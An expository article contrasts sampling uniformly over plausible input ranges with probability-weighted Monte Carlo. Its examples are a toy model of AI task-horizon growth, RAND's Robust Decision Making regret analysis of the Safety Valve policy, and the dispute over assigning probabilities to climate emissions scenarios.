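# Sampling Uniformly over Plausible Ranges versus Probability-Weighted Monte Carlo

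## Two ways to run a model when its inputs are unknown

Uniform exploration and probability-weighted Monte Carlo are two ways of using a computer model when nobody knows the right inputs. In both, the analyst runs the model many times, often thousands, with different inputs each time. In uniform exploration, the analyst spreads the inputs evenly over the values that seem possible and makes no claim about which are likely. In probability-weighted Monte Carlo, the analyst first states how likely each value is, draws the inputs accordingly, and reads the results as a forecast. Researchers who model water, energy and land use do both, as do people who model when AI will reach some level of ability.

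### Models, inputs and runs

A model here is a set of equations or rules that calculates a numerical output from numerical inputs. For example, a model might calculate the year a reservoir first runs dry from yearly rainfall, a town's population and the water each resident uses. An engineer can look up the reservoir's volume, but not the town's population in 2050.

A run is one execution of the model with one value chosen for every input. It shows what would happen under the model if the inputs had those values. For example, a reservoir might run dry in 2041 given a certain amount of rain and a certain number of people. An ensemble is the whole set of runs in a study.

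For each unknown input, the analyst picks a plausible range, from the lowest to the highest value they are willing to consider. The range is a judgment, so two competent people can choose different ones. The range for one input is a segment of a line, two ranges form a rectangle, and three form a box. Modelers use the word "box" for any number of inputs, and every point inside it is a possible run. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs, each tried at only five values, make 5^10 combinations, or nearly ten million, so analysts usually sample the box instead of running every combination.

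The term for a model input varies between fields. IM3, an American research project on how energy, water, land and urban systems interact, calls it a "factor". IM3's *Glossary* defines a factor as any model component that can affect the model's outputs, so the term covers a choice between two rival equations as well as a number.

### A small model of AI progress

One toy model is enough to show how the two practices differ. It concerns the length of task that AI systems can complete, and it has a single equation:

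time to a target = doubling time × log2(target task length / current task length)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of times the current length must double to reach the target. Multiplying it by the doubling time gives the time in months.

The measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results, relating the chance of success to the human completion time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks. It does not mean that the AI works for two hours (it is usually several times faster than a person), or that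 it can do everything a person can do in two hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest figures. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon has recently been doubling about every 3.6 months.

If the current length is 27 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, roughly what one person works in a year, the length must grow by a factor of about 74. That takes log2(74), or about 6.2, doublings.

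AI needs 6.21 doublings to reach the target, so it gets there within 24 months only if the doubling time is at most about 3.86 months (24 divided by 6.21). The doubling time is the one remaining input, and we will use 3 to 12 months as its plausible range. AI would reach the target in 18.6 months with a 3-month doubling time and in about 75 months with a 12-month one.

This model is deliberately too simple to be a forecast. For example, it assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling. That fits the equation better, but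 the pattern may not hold for tasks of several hundred hours.

The 27 hours are also uncertain, because human completion times in METR's new task set are mostly estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for error in the human times. He or she calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to 27 hours, that factor gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours, which leaves from 7.4 down to 5.0 doublings to go. Meeting the deadline would then require a doubling time between 3.2 and 4.8 months. A fuller analysis would vary both inputs and sample from the rectangle formed by their ranges, but here the current length stays at 27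 hours so that readers can check every result by hand.

The toy model covers only test tasks, and a larger doubt is whether horizons on such tidy tasks carry over to ordinary work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff assign. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The toy model uses a 50% success rate, so these ratios do not transfer to it exactly. But a starting horizon 1/33 as long would add about five doublings, and then no doubling time in the range of 3 to 12 months would meet the deadline.

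### What a probability density is

Probability-weighted Monte Carlo needs one more piece of equipment. A doubling time can take any value along a continuous scale, and the chance that it equals exactly 4 months, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero. Only a stretch of values, such as 4 to 5 months, can have a probability above zero. A probability density is a curve over the possible values, drawn so that the area under it between two points is the probability that the true value lies between them. In symbols, for a density f,

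P(a ≤ x ≤ b) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from a to b,

and the area under the whole curve is 1.

The simplest case is a flat density from 3 to 12 months. The range is 9 months wide, so the curve must have a height of 1/9 per month, and every one-month stretch within the range has a probability of 1/9. A density with a peak near 4 months makes 3.5 to 4.5 months more probable than 10 to 11 months. Probabilities are areas under the curve rather than heights. Switching the unit from months to days changes the flat density's height to about 1/274 per day but leaves the areas unchanged.

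Adding up the area from the left gives the cumulative distribution, F(x), which is the probability that the true value is x or less. It rises from 0 to 1.

### The two procedures

| Step | Uniform exploration | Probability-weighted Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What goes in | A lowest and a highest value for each input: here, 3 and 12 months. | A probability density for each input: say, a curve that peaks near 4 months and thins out toward 12. If inputs tend to move together, the analyst has to state that too. |
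| 2. How the computer picks values | Evenly over the range, so that 3 to 4 months gets as many runs as 11 to 12. | At random, in proportion to the density, so that 3 to 4 months gets many more runs than 11 to 12. |
| 3. What happens next | The model runs once for each pick. | The model runs once for each pick. |
| 4. What comes out | An ensemble that covers the box: a long list of input values, each with its result. | An ensemble in which likely values turn up often, so that a histogram of the results approximates a probability distribution. |
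| 5. What the analyst says about it | "AI reaches the target within 24 months if the doubling time is 3.86 months or less." | "The probability that AI reaches the target within 24 months is so many percent." |

Uniform exploration yields a conditional conclusion. It shows which results follow from which inputs, but not which inputs will occur. A line of algebra gives the same answer without an ensemble of runs if the model has only one input and one equation, but nobody can do the algebra when a dozen inputs interact, so the analyst has to search the ensemble for the combinations that lead to bad results.

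To draw an input in proportion to its density, the modeling program Analytica generates a random number u between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then finds the input value x for which F(x) = u, where F is the input's cumulative distribution function, according to its documentation page *Monte Carlo and probabilistic simulation*. Suppose u is 0.5. If the analyst's density has half its area below 5 months, the run uses a doubling time of 5 months, and AI reaches the target after 31 months. If the density is flat from 3 to 12 months, the same u gives a doubling time of 7.5 months, and AI reaches the target after about 47. Over a few thousand runs, more of the draws fall where the density is high.

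Random draws add noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs halves it. Ten thousand independent runs estimate the probability of meeting the deadline, under the density the analyst chose, to within about one percentage point. More runs will not correct the error if that density was a poor guess.

Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's distribution into equally probable intervals, one per run, and draws one value from each, which spreads the points more evenly than independent random draws would. Analysts can use it both to sample uniformly over plausible ranges and to run probability-weighted Monte Carlo, so a reader who sees it in a methods section cannot tell from the name alone whether the points were meant as a forecast.

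The two practices can in fact produce the same list of numbers. An analyst who believes in a flat density from 3 to 12 months and one who is merely exploring that range could run identical code and get identical ensembles. They would differ in what they had claimed at the start, and so in what they could say at the end. (Critics of uniform exploration reply that the even spread amounts to a claim about probability whatever the analyst says, because the choice of range and scale already favors some values over others.)

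IM3's *Introduction* to its guide on uncertainty makes much the same distinction in different terms. "Uncertainty quantification" requires fully specified likelihoods and yields a probability distribution for the output. "Uncertainty characterization" means running the model under alternative hypotheses to see what each implies. IM3 identifies it with exploratory modeling, the tradition that includes uniform exploration. IM3 does not rank the two. It says the choice depends on the study's purpose, the data that exist, the model's complexity, the computing power the team has available, and whether the uncertainty is well understood or "deep".

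An informal survey of IM3's team suggests that neither practice is the norm. Team members across the Earth sciences, engineering and economics most often reported studies that check how well a model reproduces past observations, and less often reported formal work with ensembles.

### Not knowing the value, and not knowing the probabilities

People can agree on an input's probabilities without knowing its value. For example, nobody knows the suit of the top card in a shuffled deck, but everybody agrees that the chance of a heart is one in four. An insurer with a century of rainfall records is in nearly the same position. It doesn't know how much rain will fall next year, but it can estimate from the records how often wet years come, as long as the climate doesn't change.

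Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model or the probabilities of its inputs. IM3's definition also covers uncertainty or disagreement about the system's boundaries and which outcomes matter.

For example, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, or about six and a half months, but the recent figure is 3.6 months. If the recent pace continues, the toy model gives about 22 months to the target, which is within the deadline. If the pace falls back to the long-run average, it gives 40 months. One analyst might center a density on the recent figure, believing that the old trend has ended. Another might center it on the long-run figure, expecting the faster pace not to last. A third might say that AI systems that speed up AI research, or a shortage of chips, could break both trends, and might decline to specify a density.

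More careful measurement would do little to reconcile them. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. A shift of that size could matter to someone who started from 3.6 months, since the threshold of 3.86 months is only 7% higher, but it is small compared with the gap between 3.6 months and 196 days. These analysts can accept the same chart, the same 27 hours and the same equation and still disagree about which part of the past the next two years will resemble.

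The definition of deep uncertainty covers two different problems, "do not know" and "cannot agree." A person working alone may have no idea whether a doubling time under 4 months deserves a probability of 10% or 60%, and may feel that any figure would be invented. A committee can face deep uncertainty even when every member holds a precise density, if the densities conflict and nobody has the standing to choose among them. People may also disagree about the model itself. A reader persuaded by Naam would object to the toy model regardless of the range or density chosen, because they think it measures progress on the wrong tasks.

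Everyone knows the odds for the suit of a face-down card, so sampling the four suits without mentioning those odds would discard known information. For inputs like the doubling time, which have no agreed odds, analysts defend exploring a range without likelihoods.

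## The case for exploring ranges without likelihoods

The argument for running models without likelihoods grew out of the question of why some large computer models succeed and others fail. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, told a made-up story about American military chiefs who commission a complete simulation of combat to help them choose weapons. The program grows to several million lines of code, nobody can easily explain its results, and its owners eventually abandon it and start on a successor. Size alone did not explain the failure, since simulations of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions were also very large and worked well. Bankes, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, thought the difference was that engineers can check a simulated wing against a real one, but nobody can fight a world war several times to check a combat model.

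In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1993) concluded that a run of a model that cannot be checked is a "computational experiment", which shows what follows from a set of assumptions, rather than a prediction. Bankes called reasoning from many such experiments "exploratory modeling" and contrasted it with putting everything known into one model and using that model to predict.

Sampling across plausible ranges can settle some arguments without any probabilities. A single plausible run in which a policy fails refutes the claim that it cannot fail. And if one policy beats its rivals at every combination of values in the ranges, it is the best choice whatever the probabilities are, because no weighting of those combinations can put a rival ahead.

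In the 1992 paper, Bankes expected analysts to use their judgment to look for critical cases, since they could never run every case. Bankes did not ask for even sampling, which is now one of two standard techniques. Moallemi, Kwakkel and colleagues (2020) call it "open exploration" in *Exploratory modeling for analyzing coupled human-natural systems under uncertainty*. The other technique is "directed search", in which an algorithm looks for the inputs or policies that produce a particular result, such as the worst one.

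### Why a rough probability might be worse than none

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND book about choices whose effects last for decades, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) responded at length to the argument that decisions need probabilities, so analysts should make the best estimates they can. They agreed that when analysts have a solid basis for their probabilities, the only logically consistent way to decide is to weight each outcome by its likelihood and choose the option with the best average. They objected to using this method without that basis.

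A new technology or a political revolution could dominate the next century, and nobody has frequency data to estimate the chance of either. Asking experts does not solve this, because they consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. People in a dispute also know which assumptions favor which policies, so they will tend to choose probabilities that support what they already wanted. Lempert and his co-authors thought that scientists might agree on probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but saw no prospect of agreement on the chance that new technology will make emissions much cheaper to cut.

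A policy chosen as the best for one set of probabilities can also do badly if those probabilities are wrong. Lempert and colleagues therefore looked for a "robust" policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

In *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, Katzav, Thompson and colleagues offer a test for whether a probability has a solid basis. They accept a probability density for a future quantity in two circumstances. In the first, forecasters have checked many earlier forecasts against new observations, as weather forecasters do when they count how often it rained after they announced a 40% chance of rain. In the second, the theory behind the forecast is so well confirmed that scientists know how much the model's simplifications matter,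 as they may when they use gravity to predict how planets move. Climate projections several decades ahead meet neither condition, so Katzav and colleagues would rather not express them as densities.

They also describe a more permissive position, under which experts may publish their best density if they warn that it is unreliable to an unknown degree. But such warnings get lost. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took the range that held 90% of its models' temperature results but judged only that the real temperature had at least a 66% probability of falling inside it. Researchers who study the effects of climate change typically take no inputs from outside the models' range, so they can leave out up to a third of the probability without noticing. People who explore ranges could make the same mistake of treating a range as if it covered everything.

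In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, the statistician Stark (2022) attacks unfounded numbers more broadly. He coined the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number to something and then concluding that the result must be meaningful because it is a number. He thinks this often happens with probabilities, because people use the word "probability" both for the behavior of dice and for ignorance. Stark argues that combining measured chances with personal degrees of belief is like treating one person who weighs a parcel and another who only thinks hard about its weight as if both had weighed it.

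He points out that if all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads lies somewhere between 0 and 1, infinitely many probability densities fit what you know. Choosing the flat one adds information that the range doesn't contain. An analyst can therefore explore a range and, without contradiction, refuse to call its values equally likely.

Some of Stark's objections also apply to exploratory modeling, though. He objects to untested models as well as untested probabilities, and the model that Lempert and his co-authors used to simulate the 21st century was simple and could not be tested. He also objects to measuring unlike things, such as human lives and environmental damage, on a single scale. The calculation described below does this.

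### Possibility instead of probability

Katzav and colleagues would replace densities with possibility theory, which has its own mathematics. Each value x gets a degree of possibility π(x) between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible), and at least one value must get a 1. The possibility of a set of values A is the highest degree found anywhere in it:

Π(A) = sup π(x), taken over all x in A.

The possibility of a range is the supremum ("sup"), in effect the maximum, of the possibilities of the values in it, so the possibilities of separate ranges do not add up as probabilities do. One study that Katzav and colleagues discuss treats a sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 meters by 2100, under high emissions, as fully possible, and gives lower degrees of possibility to values outside that range. The lower half, 0.52 to 0.75 meters, then has a possibility of 1, as do the upper half and the whole range.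 A flat density over the same range would give each half a probability of 50%.

The same reasoning applies to the toy model of AI progress from the previous section. If every doubling time from 3 to 12 months is fully possible, then it is fully possible that AI reaches the target within 24 months and also fully possible that it doesn't. An analyst who knows only the range can't justify a stronger conclusion.

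The theory is also little help to someone who has to pay for precautions, because when success and failure are both fully possible, it gives no way to decide how much to spend on avoiding failure. One alternative is to ignore likelihood and choose the option whose worst result is least bad compared with the alternatives. Lempert and colleagues discuss a rule of this kind, described by the statistician Leonard Savage, and note that it can give clearly unreasonable answers because a single improbable disaster can determine the choice. They wanted a method that would take such disasters seriously without letting them alone determine the choice.

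### Looking for failures

The argument for even coverage is most practical in their first step, finding where a policy fails. Suppose an analyst's densities give all the futures in which a policy fails a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. A probability-weighted ensemble of 2,278 runs (the size of one discussed below) would contain two or three failures on average, and about one such ensemble in ten would contain none. From two or three failures, the analyst could hardly tell which inputs they had in common. An even sample covers the corners of the box that the analyst thought unlikely as densely as the rest, so it would still include them if the densities were wrong.

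The advantage of even sampling shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If a policy fails only when each of ten inputs lies in the worse half of its range, the failures occupy (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, of the box. An even sample would then contain failures no more often than the weighted sample did. This is one reason to add a directed search.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* uses a model that divides the world into a rich North and a poor South and follows their economies, populations and pollution to 2100. One policy, called No Increase, requires both regions to stop the growth of emissions intensity by 2010, whatever the cost. It looked robust in the first set of runs. The team then ran a computer search that started from 500 random points within the plausible ranges and moved from each toward futures where No Increase did worse.

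They measured "worse" by regret, which is the gap between a policy's result in some future and the result of the best available policy in that same future:

regret(j, f) = max over j′ of performance(j′, f) − performance(j, f),

where j is the policy in question, f is the future, and j′ runs over all the policies under comparison. In the worst future that the search found, cutting pollution in the South costs about ten times as much as it has historically, and the environment can absorb nearly ten times today's pollution. No Increase forces the South to pay anyway, and its economy collapses. The policy scores −7% on an index of human welfare and the environment. The best alternative scores 6%, so the regret is 13 percentage points.

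One can learn from that future without knowing its probability. The team redesigned the policy in response. The new version, called Safety Valve, sets the same goal but relaxes it in any region where meeting it would cost more than 1% of GDP.

Later work by the same researchers turned this cycle into a general method, Robust Decision Making. As described in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006), analysts propose a policy, identify the clusters of futures in which it does badly, and weigh the tradeoffs of guarding against them. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (2013), Lempert, Popper and colleagues contrast this search for a good decision under an unpredictable future with the usual practice of starting from a best estimate of what will happen.

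A search for failures also turns up futures nobody believes in. In *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, Pruyt, Auping and colleagues describe a Dutch study of an aging population whose most extreme levels of government spending were practically impossible, because the modelers had deliberately left out the way governments change policy as costs rise. In Safety Valve's worst future, which is almost as strange, epidemics repeatedly devastate the South while its leaders, who place no value on health, do nothing about the pollution that causes them. Lempert and colleagues call this future perverse and say that a group making a real decision might throw it out. They still prefer to include too many futures rather than too few, because people can delete an absurd run but cannot examine one that nobody made.

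### The Safety Valve calculation

Safety Valve still failed in some futures, so the team had to consider whether those failures justified choosing something else.

They began with 5,000 points spread evenly through the box by Latin hypercube sampling. They then discarded every run whose population in 2050 looked implausible, which meant anything outside 700 million to 1.5 billion people in the North or 7 to 15 billion in the South. That left 2,278 runs. (The book says that they discarded 2,729. The two figures add up to 5,007, so one of them is slightly off.)

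Next they classified a run as a failure if Safety Valve's regret was above 2%, which gave 51 failures and 2,227 successes. The policy with the lowest average regret across the failures was M12, which sets looser limits than Safety Valve but enforces them regardless of cost.

Finally, they introduced a single unknown number, φ (the Greek letter phi), for how many times as likely a failing future is as a succeeding one. If φ is 1, all 2,278 futures are equally likely. If φ is 10, each of the 51 failures is ten times as likely as each of the 2,227 successes. The expected regret of a policy j is then a weighted average:

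E(j) = [N_S × E(j, S) + φ × N_F × E(j, F)] / [N_S + φ × N_F].

Safety Valve succeeds in N_S = 2,227 runs and fails in N_F = 51. Policy j's average regret is E(j, S) over the first group and E(j, F) over the second.

When φ is small, Safety Valve has lower expected regret than M12. As φ rises, the failures get more weight and the gap narrows, until the two policies have equal expected regret when φ is nearly 10. So a decision-maker should keep Safety Valve unless they believe that any given failing future is nearly ten times as likely as any other future.

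The team then asked a panel of RAND experts to suggest surprises that might defeat the policy. One was a technological leap that makes economic growth much less polluting. When the team repeated the procedure with this surprise included, 61 of the 2,264 plausible runs were failures, and the best alternative changed. A failing future now needed to be only about five times as likely as any other to justify switching. The team judged that this did not seriously weaken the case for Safety Valve.

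Lempert and colleagues describe the method as consistent with ordinary probability theory but carried out in reverse order. Analysts usually estimate probabilities first and then calculate the best policy. With this method, they start with a promising policy and calculate how probable its failures would have to be to justify abandoning it. Decision-makers judge probabilities only at the end, and only for the futures that could change their minds.

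### What "ten times as likely" amounts to

A factor of ten sounds like a high bar, but it applies to each failing future separately, and there are few of them in the ensemble. To get the total probability of failure, multiply the 51 failures by 10 and divide by the total weight:

p = (10 × 51) / (2,227 + 10 × 51) = 510 / 2,737 ≈ 0.19.

So the decision-maker should drop Safety Valve if they think it has more than about a 19% chance of failing. "About one chance in five" describes the same threshold as "ten times as likely as any other future", but sounds less reassuring.

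The total probability is also the better number to report, because φ depends on how many failing runs happen to be in the box. Let A be the extra regret that M12 causes, on average, in the futures where Safety Valve succeeds. Let B be the extra regret that Safety Valve causes, on average, in the futures where it fails. Switching to M12 pays when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, so the thresholds are

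p* = A / (A + B) and φ* = (A / B) × (N_S / N_F).

The numbers of runs appear in the formula for φ* but not in the one for p*. With φ* at 10, A/B is 510/2,227, or about 0.23. Keeping Safety Valve when it fails therefore causes about 4.4 times as much regret as switching from it when it succeeds.

Suppose the analysts had chosen wider ranges and found 102 failures instead of 51, with the same 2,227 successes and the same average regrets in each group. Then φ* would be 5 instead of 10, although the total probability needed for a switch would still be 510/2,737. φ* would also fall if they sampled more heavily where regret is high, which the authors suggest as a way to find more failures. With 510 failures, φ* would be 1, and the book's sentence would have become "keep Safety Valve unless failing futures are more likely than others", even though the policy had not changed. So the preference for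 including too many futures, though sensible for finding failures, can distort the calculation of φ.

For the technology surprise, a φ of 5 with 61 failures and 2,203 successes gives 305/2,508, so the threshold falls from about 19% to about 12%. Someone who put the chance of failure at 15% in both cases would keep Safety Valve under the first threshold and drop it under the second. A small part of the fall in φ from 10 to 5 comes only from the larger number of failures. If failures had been as rare among the runs as before, φ would have been about 6.

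The 19% figure has a weakness too. It stays fixed only if the average regrets stay fixed, and those averages depend on how the runs within each group are weighted. In a footnote the authors state that they weighted them all equally. An equal weight for every run in an even sample is, in effect, a flat density over that part of the box, which is the kind of assumption the method was meant to avoid. If the worst failures were more likely than the mild ones, the average cost of keeping Safety Valve when it fails might be twice as high. The threshold would then drop from 19% to about 10%. Different weights could even make some policy other than M12 the best alternative. The footnote says that analysts could try other distributions within each group, or give different odds to different kinds of failure, but each such step brings back some of the probabilities they had hoped to do without. (Whether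 results really are insensitive to sampling, an assumption called scenario neutrality, is something researchers have since tested.)

The method still reduces what people have to agree on. Once they accept the averages, they don't need a density for each input, only a view on whether failure is more or less likely than 19%. Committee members who put it at 2%, 5% and 15% might not agree on a density, but they all reach the same decision. If another member says 30%, the committee knows it has to resolve whether the probability is above or below 19%.

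A break-even probability is less useful to someone who has no idea of the actual probability. In the toy model, suppose an agency can prepare now for AI reaching the target within 24 months, which requires a doubling time of 3.86 months or less. Preparing costs 1 unit and would avoid 5 units of damage if AI did arrive that soon. The agency's regret is therefore 1 if it prepares needlessly and 4 if it fails to prepare when it should have, so it should prepare if the probability of such a short doubling time is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. An official who can only place that probability between 10% and 60% still can't tell whether to prepare, because the range includes values on both sides of 20%.

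## The case for weighting inputs by probability

Defenders of probability-weighted Monte Carlo would tell an undecided official to settle on a probability, because the decision depends on it. Investors also need probabilities, because an asset's value is the probability-weighted average of its possible payments, discounted for delay. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) argue in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* that without probabilities for these scenarios, investors cannot begin a valuation and policymakers cannot tell a present danger from a remote one.

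### What a distribution lets an analyst calculate

In the toy model of AI progress, suppose an analyst thinks that METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months is the best guide to the next two years, but is far from certain. The analyst could represent this belief with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a quantity that cannot fall below zero, and it makes a doubling time of less than half the median exactly as likely as one of more than twice the median.

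With a median of 3.6 months and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the natural logarithm, the doubling time has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 2.4 and 5.4 months. AI meets the 24-month deadline if the doubling time D is at most 3.86 months, and the probability of that is

P(D ≤ 3.86) = Φ[(ln 3.86 − ln 3.6) / 0.4] ≈ Φ(0.17) ≈ 0.57,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

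For the agency that can spend 1 unit to avoid 5 units of damage, preparing avoids an average of 0.57 × 5, or about 2.9 units of damage. Preparing would therefore be worthwhile even at more than twice the cost. The agency could not have calculated this benefit from the 20% break-even threshold alone.

The distribution also gives AI a 5% chance of reaching the target within 11.6 months, a 50% chance within 22.4 and a 95% chance within 43. An agency that wants to be 95% sure of finishing its preparations first therefore has less than a year. Slow cases pull the average time up to 24.2 months, slightly past the deadline, even though AI is more likely than not to meet it. A single run at the best guess of 3.6 months would not have shown any of this.

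### Who supplies the odds if experts do not

After the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000, climate researchers argued about whether experts owe the public probabilities. Six modeling teams had built 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100, all without climate policy, around four storylines. For example, one storyline describes a globalizing world with fast economic growth, and another describes a world where trade barriers slow innovation. The authors named no most likely scenario, assigned no probabilities, and warned that the clustering of scenarios did not show how likely any of them was. But a caption in the report described all 40 as "equally valid", which a reader could easily take to mean equally likely.

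The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. He later gave the example that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they also hear how probable that is. Schneider knew that any probabilities for emissions would be subjective, but he argued that somebody's subjective probabilities would guide policy in any case, and that the researchers who built the scenarios could make better estimates than the people who used them.

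The way people have used scenarios supports this. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, observe that users sometimes pick a few scenarios and ignore the rest, or treat them all as equally probable. Parson, Burkett and colleagues (2007), in *Global-Change Scenarios*, report that an assessment of how climate change might affect the United States relied on a single emissions scenario. Lack of time forced that choice, and nobody claimed that the scenario was certain, but the results covered no other scenario.

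Rebonato and colleagues point out another way that omitting probabilities can mislead. To produce a scenario, modelers often combine a story about society with a target for greenhouse gas concentrations, then have a model find a path that fits both. Sometimes the model finds one only after they push its settings to their limits. That scenario then appears in the published set, without a warning, alongside those the model produced easily.

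### The reply from the scenarios' authors

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two members of the team behind the scenarios, answered Schneider two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. In *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008) summarize Grübler and Nakicenovic's central argument: social systems differ fundamentally from the systems natural scientists study.

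Two inputs to a climate forecast illustrate the difference. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has one true value, which scientists can estimate more accurately with better observations. Emissions in 2100 don't have a value yet because they depend on future inventions and laws, and the IPCC report called accurate prediction of them virtually impossible.

Emissions also depend on the forecast itself. Governments may act to prevent very high emissions if experts say they are probable, and may relax if experts say they are improbable. The probability of high emissions therefore depends partly on what the governments asking for it will decide to do. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider such reactions largely impossible to predict.

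Nakicenovic developed the case further with Robert Lempert, the RAND researcher behind Safety Valve, and other colleagues in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic et al., 2004). They repeat Lempert's doubts about probabilities for social and technological change, and add that decision-makers have good reason to expect the 21st century to differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. They also dispute that expert probabilities would keep politics out. Decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose distributions fit their own values and priorities, so the choice of expert could bring back the politically chosen odds that Schneider feared.

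Population, income and technology influence each other, so if the analyst draws each independently from its own distribution, some runs will combine values that make no sense together. For the same reason, the IPCC told users of its scenarios not to take population from one and economic growth from another.

According to van Vuuren and colleagues, Schneider answered that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for systems they cannot measure. This is a fair point, but it doesn't address how people react to forecasts. A stronger answer is that experts can give probabilities on the condition that governments adopt no climate policy. The forecast then doesn't have to predict climate policy, which is one of the main reactions to it. All the scenarios from 2000 already made that assumption.

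van Vuuren and colleagues tried a compromise along similar lines. They attached no probabilities to the storylines, but within each storyline they gave inputs such as income growth and oil resources probability distributions that fitted the story. They expected this to be easier because someone who assumes that globalization proceeds quickly can say more about economic growth than someone who assumes nothing. Across the storylines, total emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion metric tons of carbon. A user who wants one probability for the whole range still has to weight the storylines.

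The dispute continued inside the IPCC, whose *Describing Scientific Uncertainties in Climate Change to Support Analysis of Risk* (2004) records a workshop where 79 experts discussed how the next assessment should treat uncertainty. They agreed that authors should show probability densities only where confidence in the underlying science was high. They also suggested considering distributions for the drivers of emissions, but acknowledged that very little research existed to support such estimates.

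### Wigley and Raper's 109,375 runs

Two weeks after Grübler and Nakicenovic's reply, the climate scientists Wigley and Raper published the kind of calculation Schneider had asked for. The IPCC had recently projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 without climate policy, but had given no probabilities for that range. *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* supplied some.

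1. They chose five uncertain inputs. These were emissions, climate sensitivity, the carbon cycle (which determines how much carbon dioxide stays in the air), the cooling effect of small airborne particles, and the speed at which heat mixes into the deep ocean.
2. They gave 35 of the IPCC's emissions scenarios equal weight.
3. They gave each of the other four inputs a probability distribution. The IPCC had long quoted a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity without stating how confident it was. Wigley and Raper assumed a 90% probability for that range and used a log-normal distribution with a median of 2.6°C.
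4. They cut each distribution into equally probable slices, 25 for climate sensitivity and five for each of the other three inputs, and took the median of each slice.
5. They ran a simple climate model on every combination, which took 35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 runs. Every run had the same probability, so they could find the probability of any outcome by counting.

The resulting 90% interval was 1.7 to 4.9°C, with a median of 3.06°C. Warming had a 1.7% probability of falling below the IPCC's lower limit and a 0.6% probability of exceeding its upper limit. Part of this concentration in the middle comes from combining several inputs, since an extreme result requires several of them to be extreme at once. Readers could not have known from the IPCC's range that its ends were so improbable under these assumptions.

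Wigley and Raper also tested whether the shape of the distribution for climate sensitivity mattered. In a version that varied only emissions and climate sensitivity, they replaced the log-normal distribution with a uniform one. The forecast was almost the same, with the median rising from 3.00 to 3.18°C and the 95th percentile from 4.71 to 4.95°C.

This was a mild test, because both distributions put 90% of the probability between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Changing that interval could matter much more. In *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005) cite later studies that found a significant probability of climate sensitivity above 4.5°C. They found that the chance of staying below a dangerous temperature depends heavily on how far the distribution extends upward.

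Emissions are a bigger problem for the case for probability weighting. Wigley and Raper weighted the emissions scenarios equally because the IPCC had declined to say which were more likely. They report that emissions add about as much to the uncertainty in warming as climate sensitivity does. The probabilities for one of the two most important inputs therefore depended on how many scenarios of each kind had been written. If the modeling teams had written twice as many versions of a high-emissions storyline, the calculated probability of severe warming would have risen without any new evidence.

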